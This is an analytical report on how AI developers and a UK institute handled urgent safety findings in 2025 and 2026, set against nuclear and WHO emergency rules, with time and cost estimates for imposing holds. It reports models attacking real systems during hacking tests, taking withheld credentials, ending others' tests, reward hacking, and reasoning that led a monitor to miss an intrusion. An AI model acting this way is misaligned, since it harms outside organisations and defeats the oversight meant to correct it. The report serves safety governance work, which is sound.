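On balance, the second reading fits the summer better up to 19 July, and the first fits better afterwards. OpenAI could always have stopped the tests within hours, but before the breach it had no rule requiring staff to stop when a model did something they had not authorised, even if they could see which test the action came from.

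The new 30-minute rule might not have caught the alert of 27 June. The on-call staff had an explanation that satisfied them, and they might have counted an alarm from a hacking test as false, which would have let the test continue. OpenAI's planned severity levels would deal with this better, because under them unauthorised coordination between agents is reason enough to escalate.

Stopping on 27 June would have cost little. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for OpenAI's investigation of the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting any delay to training. Even at $4 million, a $100,000 pause in one test would have been worthwhile if it had more than a 2.5% chance of preventing the breach. The $100,000 is an invented figure, set deliberately high.

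However, a pause alone would probably not have been enough. The tests stopped for about two days in early July, but the breach still happened because testing resumed before anyone with authority understood what the agents had been doing. The decision to restart on 7 July was therefore probably the most damaging one of the summer. It should have required a second approval from somebody outside the security team, and a written explanation of the models' behaviour as well as the server's faults.

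## Other urgent decisions in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic made several other difficult safety decisions between April 2025 and August 2026, and a British government institute made one while testing an Anthropic model. Three of these cases ran over a weekend, like the alerts before the Hugging Face breach. Some involved a fault in a public product, one a dangerous user, and others models whose behaviour nobody could fully explain at the time.

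### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which the company saw as a risk to users' mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a small effect on each user mattered.

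OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that the update was a mistake. Late that night, staff removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began the complete fix, which was to restore the previous version, and this took about a day.

Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests and a trial with a small share of users looked good. OpenAI went ahead, and later called this the wrong decision. It hasn't named the person who made it. Like the Friday evaluator, the testers had a worry but no measurement to support it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so its review had no way to take their doubts into account. The company has since promised to block a launch over this kind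 of problem even when the only evidence is qualitative.

Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. Software companies have long experience of withdrawing bad updates, and the old version of GPT-4o was still available, which helps explain how quickly OpenAI reversed this one.

### The Tumbler Ridge referral

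In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. In February 2026 the user became the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight people and injured 27, according to The Standard. OpenAI then contacted the police, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

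The Wall Street Journal first reported the employees' debate, but summaries of its story differ on who decided against calling the police. Fortune (2026) says the employees did, while The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* says management did. If management decided, the finding was escalated as it should have been; otherwise, senior people may never have heard the employees' concerns.

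Either way, the escalation path mostly worked. A monitor caught the messages, people read them within the month, and they discussed the right question. The problem was the threshold for a referral, which required a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". The user had described violence, but OpenAI thought the messages revealed no such plan. A faster or more senior meeting would probably have reached the same answer, because everyone would have applied the same test.

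OpenAI has since changed its position and said it would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. The statement followed a meeting with Canadian ministers, who called it "disappointing". In April 2026 Sam Altman apologised to the town in a letter.

Hindsight can make the original decision look worse than it was. Probably very few users who describe violence to a chatbot will attack anyone, so most referrals to police would be false alarms. Some would involve novelists, and others distressed teenagers for whom a police visit could make things worse.

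A company still has options between calling the police and closing the case. It could ask an outside specialist in threats of violence to read the messages and set a date to review the case. It should also search for other accounts belonging to the same person, since OpenAI disclosed that this user had a second one. Decisions about model findings should also have a scheduled review. If the duty officer decides on Friday that the stolen credential needs no hold, the record should include a time for somebody to check that decision.

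### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it could show were necessary. At the time, its Responsible Scaling Policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, applied to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 met this description but could not rule it out.

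Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company's report on the model's testing, describes how the test results reached the decision-makers. One team tested for dangerous capabilities and wrote a report, and a separate team wrote a critique of it. Both documents went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who made the decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also received the capabilities report. As a precaution, the testers included the best score any version of the model achieved during training.

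Anthropic had noticed some improvement on weapons-related tasks in its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and decided after that model's launch in February to prepare the stronger protections for the next one. In a shorter statement, Anthropic places the decision in the period before Opus 4's release, so its exact date is unclear. Because the company had up to three months to decide, the decision is poor evidence of how fast it can convene people.

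The case is more useful as an example of how to decide when the evidence is uncertain. Anthropic's policy required the stronger safeguards unless the company could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so the testers did not have to settle the scientific question first. Anthropic observed that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, so a company that waits for certainty will wait longest when the danger is most plausible.

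Anthropic could also reverse the decision. It kept testing Opus 4 and reserved the right to relax the protections if the model turned out not to need them. In the meantime, the burden on users was moderate. The new filters used extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, but they covered only a narrow range of topics, at first just biological weapons.

The same approach is harder to use in an emergency. The ASL-3 protections included more than 100 security controls, which no company can build overnight. A precautionary rule helps the duty officer only if the company has already prepared a restriction that staff can switch on.

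### A 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic prepared such a restriction for an internal model, Claude Mythos Preview, in February 2026. It had previously let staff use a new model as soon as the tests during training looked satisfactory. This time it introduced a 24-hour review before most staff could use the model in tools that let it act on their systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company did this because the model had become much more capable during training and it wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure.

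Only a small testing group had access during the 24 hours. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. For example, they replayed a week of real coding requests from Anthropic's staff, and they tried to get the model to steal its own weights. They combined their findings into one recommendation, which "research leadership" reviewed before Anthropic lifted the block. Wider internal use began on 24 February.

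The default was sensible because the model stayed off until someone approved it. Anthropic hasn't identified the research leaders or said whether the Responsible Scaling Officer was one of them.

The review found no sign that the model had harmful goals of its own, but it missed the worst behaviour. Early versions later caused most of a few dozen significant incidents inside the company. In several cases, the model obtained credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, much like the Friday finding. In another, a researcher asked it to end one test, and it ended similar tests belonging to everyone else. Anthropic discovered these problems by monitoring real use and changed the model's training in response.

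In a later retrospective, Anthropic gave several reasons for the failure. Its automated tester struggled to imitate very long working sessions, where much of the trouble occurred. A small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of tasks the whole company would give the model. The deadline also encouraged staff to look for blatant failures.

Rare behaviour is hard to find in a day, even with perfect tests. If a model misbehaves in one session out of 10,000, testers need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Anthropic's standard automated audit runs 2,300 sessions, which would give them about a one in five chance. A short review can catch a model that misbehaves often, but the company still needs monitoring and a working escalation path for rarer misbehaviour. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion and plans to repeat the review for future models, with practice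 runs on earlier versions.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company handled strange model behaviour in April 2026. Automatic monitors flagged suspicious activity, a filter then removed 95% of the main monitor's flags, and about 30 summaries a week reached a researcher. The pipeline caught several of the most important incidents but filtered out two in which the model had inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs.

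Anthropic staff reported problems on Slack, the company's internal chat system, and then weighed several factors to decide how much effort to put into an investigation. Many experts can see a chat message at once, and Anthropic formed well-staffed groups for major problems. But no particular person has to answer a message in a shared channel, which was also the weakness of Knight Capital's emails. Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't evaluated how well these investigations worked.

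### Claude's intrusions into outside organisations

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. While Anthropic was dealing with this, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident with Claude Mythos 5.

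| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 23 July | Begins its search and stops all its cybersecurity tests | |
| Friday 24 July | Identifies the three intrusions | |
| Saturday 25 July | | AI agents begin unauthorised activity during a test |
| Monday 27 July | Notifies its testing partner and the affected organisations | |
| Tuesday 28 July | | Detects the activity and contains it within about an hour |
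| Thursday 30 July | Publishes its findings | |
| Tuesday 4 August | Comments publicly on the institute's incident | Publishes its report |

The dates for Anthropic come from its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each case, Claude was doing a hacking exercise, and its instructions stated that it had no internet access. The connection was in fact open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the exercise. Claude then attacked real systems while trying to complete the exercise. In the case Anthropic considered most serious for the victim, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database containing real data.

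Anthropic stopped the tests on the day it began looking, before it had confirmed any intrusion. That was a good response to incomplete evidence. The company hasn't disclosed who gave the order. But the earliest of the three intrusions dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything either.

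The search began only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident two days earlier. This is a strong practical argument for early disclosure, since another company learned where to look from the announcement.

Anthropic identified the intrusions on a Friday and notified the victims the following Monday. It may have needed the time to confirm the facts and find the right contacts. But Claude had obtained credentials in some of these attacks, and a victim who knows a credential was stolen can cancel it in minutes. An escalation procedure should let someone send a short warning on a weekend and provide the details later.

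In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a set of tests that its first search had missed. They included a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, which extends the delay between the earliest intrusion and the stop to about six months. The company then widened its search from about 141,000 records to 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

### A revised judgement about Claude's behaviour

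In July, Anthropic described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly reasoned that the systems it attacked were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that judgement some weeks later in a fuller assessment. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had recklessly pursued their task even when this could cause harm. It also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

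In the experiments that led to the new view, investigators restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points within the original session and added evidence that its surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it generally kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. A different, internal model had stopped its attack during the original test after identifying its target as real. When investigators reran that session, the model usually continued attacking, so the original stop may have been luck.

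Anyone who triages a finding should therefore be wary of the model's explanation. The Friday log might well include reasoning by the model that the credential was available for general use. An evaluator or an automatic monitor could reasonably lower the grade after reading that. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

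The revision also shows why a company should be able to reopen a grade. If Anthropic had closed the case in July as a configuration error, it might have fixed the network but not the models' behaviour. Instead, it gave METR access to records beyond the dates of the incidents and let employees share confidential information. These terms are much broader than those given to the outside reviewers of OpenAI's breach.

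Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the restrictions ended. Internal cybersecurity tests restarted after the company added a monitor that can block an action, end the task and alert a person. Outside testers had to accept new rules. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and on 31 August some were still waiting for a manual review. The company doesn't say who approved each restart.

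### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

UK AISI's security team raised the first alarm on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. The institute declared a security incident and contained it within roughly an hour of discovery. It had run the exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions. They included an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

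The one-hour response is the fastest documented in any of these cases, but it started late. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which dates the activity from 25 to 28 July, so agents may have been acting outside their limits for up to three days. The test ran through a weekend with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off, so someone should have been monitoring it continuously. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute is now adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls, and that it searched about 40,000 older records for similar behaviour. The institute found no real-world harm, partly because the software developer refused the code.

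The most troubling part is that the two incidents overlapped. By Friday 24 July, Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a hacking exercise. The next day, agents at the institute, including Mythos 5, began doing much the same thing. The only notifications Anthropic describes went to Irregular and the affected organisations the following Monday. A warning on Friday to everyone testing the model without safeguards might have prevented the institute's incident, or at least led somebody to watch the test.

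The institute might have ignored such a warning, since it had opened the internet connection on purpose and Anthropic's problem looked accidental. But the warning would have taken only a few minutes to write. A developer's contact list for urgent findings should therefore include every outside group that has the model, with a phone number that somebody answers at weekends. Those groups need a similar number for the developer, because they can stop their own tests but only the developer can check what the model is doing elsewhere.

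When the institute published its report, a week after containing the agents, its researchers were still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real and how far it had believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios. Anthropic's fuller assessment of its own incidents did not cover this one, which the company planned to examine separately.

### Product faults and ambiguous evidence

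The six cases partly support the expectation that companies fix faults in public products within days, because they have well-tested procedures for doing so, but have no comparable record of handling ambiguous evidence about a model's aims.

| Case | Who decided | Time to a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Not disclosed | About two days from release to the first fix, three to the start of the rollback |
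| Tumbler Ridge | Employees or management; accounts differ | Account banned in June 2025; police told about eight months later, after the attack |
| Claude Opus 4 | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Safeguards in place at release, after up to three months of preparation |
| Claude Mythos Preview | "Research leadership" lifted the block | Block in place from the start, for 24 hours |
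| Claude's intrusions | Not disclosed | Same day once the search began; about six months from the earliest known intrusion |
| UK institute's test | The institute; no individual named | About an hour from discovery; up to three days from the first activity |

The GPT-4o rollback fits the first half of the pattern well. Tumbler Ridge fits it badly, because the messages came from a public product and OpenAI had an established process for handling them, yet that process led to no warning to the police. The GPT-4o response also looks slower when timed from the testers' doubts, which did not delay the release. Companies seem to act quickly on products when the fault is obvious and the remedy is familiar, but an unclear warning about a product can stall as easily as one in research.

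Anthropic's training record suggests that it can act on early and uncertain signs that a model is learning the wrong things. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after staff noticed the model addressing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned and padding its answers with disclaimers to earn a reward intended for honesty. Neither habit had hurt anyone. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month because faulty environments were arriving faster than staff could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use.

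However, Anthropic described these decisions only at the end of August, and without the details that someone designing a procedure would need. Outsiders don't know who ordered the rollback, or how long the February signs had been visible before it. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which kept the flawed environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

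Companies also choose what to publish. Millions of people could see the GPT-4o fault, so OpenAI had to explain it, whereas a company can investigate an odd log and never mention it. Companies may have made many fast, sensible decisions about ambiguous evidence without outsiders hearing of them, and they may also have failed to act on many findings. Both developers in these cases also publish more than most, so they may not be representative of the rest of the industry.

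Anthropic stopped its tests before it had confirmed an intrusion, and the institute likewise contained its agents before anyone could explain their behavior. Anthropic's explanation took weeks and changed along the way, and the institute still lacked a full one a week later. A rule requiring staff to understand a model's aims before stopping it would therefore have left the tests running.

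## How fast a decision could be reached

In the Friday evening case, the engineer on shift can stop the model's sessions at 8.10 under the severity table's default. A company without such a rule would have to work through its escalation path step by step. This section's table estimates how long each step would take. The low and high figures are all assumptions, and each middle figure is the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which suits ranges this wide.

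| Step | Low, hours | Middle, hours | High, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 1 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Reproducing the finding | 6 | 20.8 | 72 |
| Reaching the responsible officer | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6 |
| Convening the advisers | 2 | 6.9 | 24 |
| Deciding | 1 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Carrying out the order | 0.5 | 3.5 | 24 |
| All six in sequence | 11 | 39.2 | 146 |
| Provisional hold only | 2 | 8 | 38 |

If the steps run in sequence, the low figures add up to 1 + 6 + 0.5 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 11 hours and the high ones to 8 + 72 + 6 + 24 + 12 + 24 = 146 hours. If the clock starts at 7.40 on Friday evening, the final decision takes effect between 6.40 on Saturday morning and 9.40 the following Thursday evening. Reproducing the finding takes 55% of the low total and 49% of the high total.

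A provisional hold needs only triage (1 to 8 hours), the officer's decision (0.5 to 6 hours) and someone to carry out the order (0.5 to 24 hours). That takes 2 to 38 hours in total, so the model stops between 9.40 on Friday evening and 9.40 on Sunday morning.

All of these totals exclude the four and a half hours between the first sign at 3.10 and the evaluator reading the log. It is unlikely that every step would take its longest time, but this is more likely than it seems because a holiday weekend slows several steps at once.

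### Steps that can overlap

Staff can phone the officer and the advisers while engineers rerun the session to reproduce the finding, so the two steps together take only as long as the longer one. In the low estimate, the rerun takes 6 hours and the calls take 2.5, so the total falls from 11 hours to 8.5. The middle estimate falls from 39 hours to about 31, and the high estimate from 146 to 116.

Engineers can also prepare to carry out the order before anyone gives it, for example by listing every place where the model is running. Lawyers can draft a report to the authorities at the same time. Triage has to come first because it establishes what to reproduce and whom to call. The final decision has to wait for the evidence.

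If the steps overlap, the advisers may meet before there is much to discuss, and then have to meet again. That seems a small drawback for saving up to 30 hours, but the saving can't grow much, since the rerun now takes well over half of the total time.

### Correcting the estimates

The cases from 2025 and 2026 give real times for three of the steps.

| Step | Assumed hours | Documented times | Revised hours |
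|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 1 to 8 | OpenAI's monitoring rule gives staff 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false | 0.5 to 8 |
| Reproducing the finding | 6 to 72 | Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours, but needed weeks to revise its explanation of Claude's intrusions | 6 to 336 |
| Carrying out the order | 0.5 to 24 | OpenAI can stop research output in 35 seconds, but in July it found one last version of a model ten days after the first stop | 0.01 to 240 |

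The 336 hours assume that "weeks" means two weeks, a deliberately low estimate. With these corrections, the full sequence takes between 10 and 626 hours. The low end barely changes, but the high end rises from six days to 26. A company that waits for a full explanation before deciding anything could easily wait a month.

The revised hold takes about an hour at best, roughly as long as the UK AI Security Institute took to contain its agents. On 19 July, OpenAI took five hours and 34 minutes from the alert to the first stop, slightly more than the 4.5 hours allowed in the middle column for triage and reaching the officer. The high figure for a hold becomes 254 hours, which is the time to stop the last copy. Most copies would stop much sooner.

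A developer can avoid searching for copies by using a broad control. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 20 July the company temporarily shut down the whole container service it used for training. Training jobs run in containers, which are isolated environments, so shutting down the service stops every job that depends on it, including harmless ones. OpenAI does not say how many hours the shutdown took.

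### Nuclear plants

US nuclear plants have to meet much shorter time limits. Most of the limits below come from eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (2026), part of the government's online federal regulations. The times for staffing the response centres come from guidance by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the plants' regulator.

| Task | Limit |
|---|---|
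| Assess, classify and declare an emergency | 15 minutes after operators have the indications |
| Notify state and local authorities | 15 minutes after the declaration |
| Notify the NRC | Immediately after the local authorities, and within an hour of the declaration |
| Staff the technical and operational support centres | 60 minutes for the first group and 90 for the next, after an Alert or anything more serious |
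| Staff the centre that manages the overall response | 60 minutes after a Site Area Emergency or anything more serious |
| Exercise the plant's emergency plan | Every two years, with drills in between |

A plant's operators may not use the first 15 minutes as a grace period to fix the fault and avoid declaring an emergency. They may take protective action before declaring one, as long as the authorities can still act to protect the public. An AI developer could adopt both rules unchanged. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff repaired a server that agents had taken over, and the tests resumed two days later. The ban on a grace period is meant to prevent something close to this.

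The staffing times are longer because the plant can begin responding without its experts. NRC's *Technical Basis for the Proposed Guidance in NUREG-0654/FEMA-REP-1, Section II.B* explains that one person, typically the shift manager, holds command from the start, and specialists later take over some of the work. Older guidance called for two groups of specialists, one after 30 minutes and the other after 60. NRC staff proposed adding half an hour to each time because drills had shown that the people on shift could cope for that long. Plants may propose alternatives.

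These limits follow from an estimate of how soon people could be hurt. The NRC assumes in its planning that a major release of radioactive material could begin between half an hour and several hours after an accident starts. AI developers have no comparable estimate. It would be hard to make one because a model can misuse a credential in seconds, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted days.

Plants also have to report the percentage of their classifications, notifications and protective recommendations that were both timely and accurate, according to the NRC. Actual emergencies and evaluated exercises both count, and a plant cannot exclude an event because it went badly. If only speed counted, a plant could score well by quickly declaring the wrong emergency. An AI developer could publish the same percentage without revealing anything about its models.

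### The WHO's Emergency Committee

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a process for declaring emergencies that more closely resembles an AI developer's advisory process, because the evidence is often incomplete and the advisers have other jobs. The WHO Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* describes the usual order, in which the Director-General assesses the event, consults the affected countries and then seeks the views of an Emergency Committee.

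WHO's emergency committee on the 2009 influenza pandemic first met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. The Director-General declared an emergency on the day of the meeting, a Saturday. In 2024, the committee on mpox also met on the day of the declaration, and formal recommendations to countries followed five days later (WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*).

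A quick meeting doesn't guarantee a quick decision. The WHO's 15-member emergency committee on COVID-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and again on 30 January, before the WHO declared an emergency, according to one of the committee's members (Jee, 2020, *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*). The experts were available in the first week, so better contact details would not have brought the declaration forward. The time budget therefore lists "convening" and "deciding" in separate rows.

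On Sunday 17 May 2026 the WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The Emergency Committee, which usually meets before a declaration, met that Tuesday (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola*, 2026). No Director-General had done this before, according to PHM (2026), a health campaign network that follows the WHO's meetings. An AI company could similarly let one person impose a hold on Friday and have advisers review it over the weekend.

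The same epidemic shows that speed matters less once a measure is in place. The committee met again for five hours on 18 August, and the Director-General acted on its advice six days later (WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026)), with the emergency in force throughout.

### What AI developers can borrow

Nuclear operators can classify an emergency in 15 minutes largely because they agreed beforehand what would count as one. Federal rules define four classes: a notification of unusual events, an alert, a site area emergency and a general emergency. Operators determine the class by comparing readings, such as the pressure inside the reactor's containment building, with preset thresholds called action levels. Plants agree on the initial action levels with state and local authorities, the NRC approves them, and the plants review them with those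 authorities every year.

AI developers mostly lack agreed severity levels, and OpenAI promised them only in August 2026. Even with such levels, no instrument measures a model's intentions, so 15 minutes is too short to establish why a model used someone else's credential. It is probably long enough to establish that nobody authorised the use, which is all a hold requires.

The WHO's rules are a better model for evidence that no instrument can measure. Under the health regulations, a country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event meets at least two of four criteria. *Global Public Health Security* lists the criteria as a serious impact on public health, an unusual or unexpected event, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of restrictions on trade or travel. Each requires some judgement, so the regulations include worked examples. They also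 list a few diseases, such as smallpox, for which a single case is enough to require notification.

An AI developer could write its own four questions:

- Could the behaviour cause serious harm?
- Did it surprise the people who know the model best?
- Could other sessions or related models be doing the same?
- Could it reach systems outside the company?

Two yes answers would be enough for a hold. On Friday evening, the second question is clearly a yes because no test predicted the behaviour, and the third is a yes because several dozen sessions of the same model are running. The evaluator could reach both answers in a few minutes. The company could also list behaviours that justify a hold after a single case, such as a model copying its own weights.

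It should avoid adding many more questions. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards warned in 2007 against protective strategies so complicated that they slow decisions during an emergency, and the agency's staff agreed, according to an NRC document.

Some features of these fields don't carry over to AI developers. Federal law backs a plant's limits, whereas a developer would set its own. Evacuating a town is much harder to reverse than pausing a model, so a developer can reasonably act on weaker evidence. A WHO declaration triggers advice to governments. The times above therefore measure only how quickly the organisation can decide, not how quickly anyone carries out the decision.

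### What would slow a real case

Gathering evidence is likely to cause the longest delay. Suppose the model takes an unauthorised credential in one session out of 200. Engineers would need about 600 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it happen again. If each session lasts four hours, the test takes 24 hours when the company can safely run 100 sessions at a time, but five days when it can run only 20. A developer can shorten this step by keeping secure computing capacity free for such tests.

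A failed attempt leaves room for argument. Colleagues who want the model back will point out that 600 sessions went well, the evaluator will reply that the original session had a particular shared folder and a particular error, and both could be right. The model's written reasoning may not settle the matter either. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's ability to rely on such reasoning for monitoring was "progressively diminishing". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that his reasons include models getting better at manipulating their reasoning and at solving problems without writing it down.

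A launch date also slows decisions, but less visibly. An executive whose launch is days away may keep asking for one more test before agreeing to a hold, and each request sounds responsible. These extra tests favour the launch if the model keeps running in the meantime, and caution if it is off. The company should therefore decide, before anyone asks for more evidence, whether the model will run during further tests.

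Legal review can also take hours, since a written statement that the model is dangerous could start a reporting deadline or appear in a lawsuit. Lawyers have good reason to check what the company tells regulators and customers, but they don't need to approve a hold. A duty officer can record the hold as a precaution without admitting fault or concluding anything about the cause.

Dependence on AI agents could disrupt the technical and legal work. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. One team had stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with faulty experiments, and posts in a main technical support channel had declined as agents took over troubleshooting. The average lawyer at the company gets more than 85% of their AI-generated text from Codex, its agent tool, according to OpenAI's *How agents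 are transforming work*.

If the suspect model powers those agents, the company must either let the model help investigate itself or switch it off and lose much of its capacity to investigate. If agents provide 3.1 days of work for each human day and all of them become unavailable, the team keeps 1 ÷ 4.1, or about 24%, of its capacity, and an analysis that would have taken 24 hours takes 98. This is close to a worst case, because people still direct the work and can do some of it better than the agents. A developer could avoid most of the loss by keeping an older model, or one from another company, ready for investigations, though an older model from the same family may share the fault.

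### Why each hour of delay costs more

In mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output for each human day. That is an overstatement, because OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

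Running time is the right measure for a dangerous model, though, because the model can cause harm whenever it runs. For the same amount of human work, a four-hour delay in August exposed a company like OpenAI to as much agent activity as a 12-hour delay would have when the ratio of agent activity to human work was one to one, and meetings have not become three times faster since then.

If 40 sessions are left running on Friday evening, they will run for a total of 440 hours under the fastest version of the six-step sequence and 5,840 hours, or 730 working days, under the slowest. Stopping them at 8.10 would limit the total after the evaluator's call to 20 hours. Most of this activity would be harmless even if the model had a serious fault, but someone would have to check it afterwards, and colleagues might already have built on the results.

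Delay could become less harmful if monitoring also became faster and blocked dangerous actions as they occurred. Pachocki doubts that monitoring is keeping up. He expects confidence in it to increasingly constrain AI progress, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

### Holding early or waiting

Supporters of early default holds point to cases where staff investigated while a system kept doing damage. OpenAI's 30-minute rule reflects this view, as does the Toyota cord that O'Brien and colleagues cite. People who favour waiting worry about false alarms and hasty mistakes. If false alarms take the model offline every weekend, engineers will stop trusting the evaluators, and some will find ways to keep their sessions running.

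Nuclear regulators are having a similar debate. In July 2025 the NRC agreed to consider rules that would make protective measures likely to do more good than harm, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm* (2025). A petitioner had argued that long evacuations can kill many times more people than the radiation would, 12 times more in one scenario. The agency will also reconsider whether plants should still issue protective recommendations within the 15-minute notification window, which was based on the assumption that a release could begin within half an hour. In July 2026, the NRC (2026) separately proposed more flexible emergency planning for all reactor types.

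The petitioner's point applies to a public product that hospitals depend on, but only weakly to an internal programming tool. Pachocki sees the need to build defences as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. By that argument, a hold could also delay work that protects people from other dangerous systems. This is a reason to worry about a delay of months, but it has little bearing on a delay of one weekend.

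Adding time to the earlier rule for a hold shows what the two sides disagree about. As before, *p* is the probability that the danger is real, but let *h* now be the harm per hour from leaving a dangerous model running, and *c* the cost per hour of a hold. Let *T* be the number of hours until a check settles the question, and *F* the fixed cost of imposing any hold, such as restarting jobs and losing some goodwill. Holding now costs *F* + *cT*, whether or not the danger is real. Waiting has an expected cost of *phT*. The two are equal when

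*p* = (*F* + *cT*) / *hT* = *c/h* + *F/hT*

Above this probability, the company should hold. The figures in the following example are all invented. Suppose the 40 sessions each do work worth $50 an hour, so *c* is $2,000, and set *F* at $20,000. Let *h* be $100,000, the hourly cost of a breach that does $4 million of damage over 40 hours.

| Time until a check settles the question | Cost of holding now | Harm from waiting if the danger is real | Probability at which they balance |
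|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $21,000 | $50,000 | 42% |
| 24 hours | $68,000 | $2.4 million | 2.8% |
| 72 hours | $164,000 | $7.2 million | 2.3% |

The balance between checking first and holding at once depends heavily on how long the check takes. If half an hour of phone calls can settle the question, they are worth making before anyone is disturbed, unless the danger already looks about as likely as not. If the calls don't settle it, the next check is a rerun that takes a day, and a 3% probability of danger is then enough to justify a hold. A developer can give some weight to each side by allowing a short check and then holding if the question is still open, as under OpenAI's 30-minute rule and the default in the severity table.

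At the 2.8% balance point for a 24-hour check, about 34 of every 35 holds would be false alarms. People who warn about lost trust are in effect arguing that *F* is much larger than $20,000. If *F* were $200,000, the balance point would rise to about 10%. A developer can find out which figure is closer by asking engineers after each hold what it cost them. It can also reduce *F* by explaining every hold promptly, and reduce *c* by stopping only the affected feature.

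If the hold also delays a launch at a cost of $50,000 an hour, the balance point for a 24-hour check rises much further, to 53%. An executive who demands strong evidence just before a launch may therefore be right from the company's point of view. But the company would bear the whole cost of a late launch and perhaps only part of the harm to others, so *h* is easy to underestimate. Developers should therefore decide, at a time when no launch is close, how much evidence a hold needs.

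OpenAI's experience suggests that a hold can also waste less computing power than it might appear to. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August, the computing power allocated to that class of model fell by a further 59%, but other models used about 85% of the freed capacity. If those models have the same fault, however, this substitution could weaken the hold by moving the danger to them.

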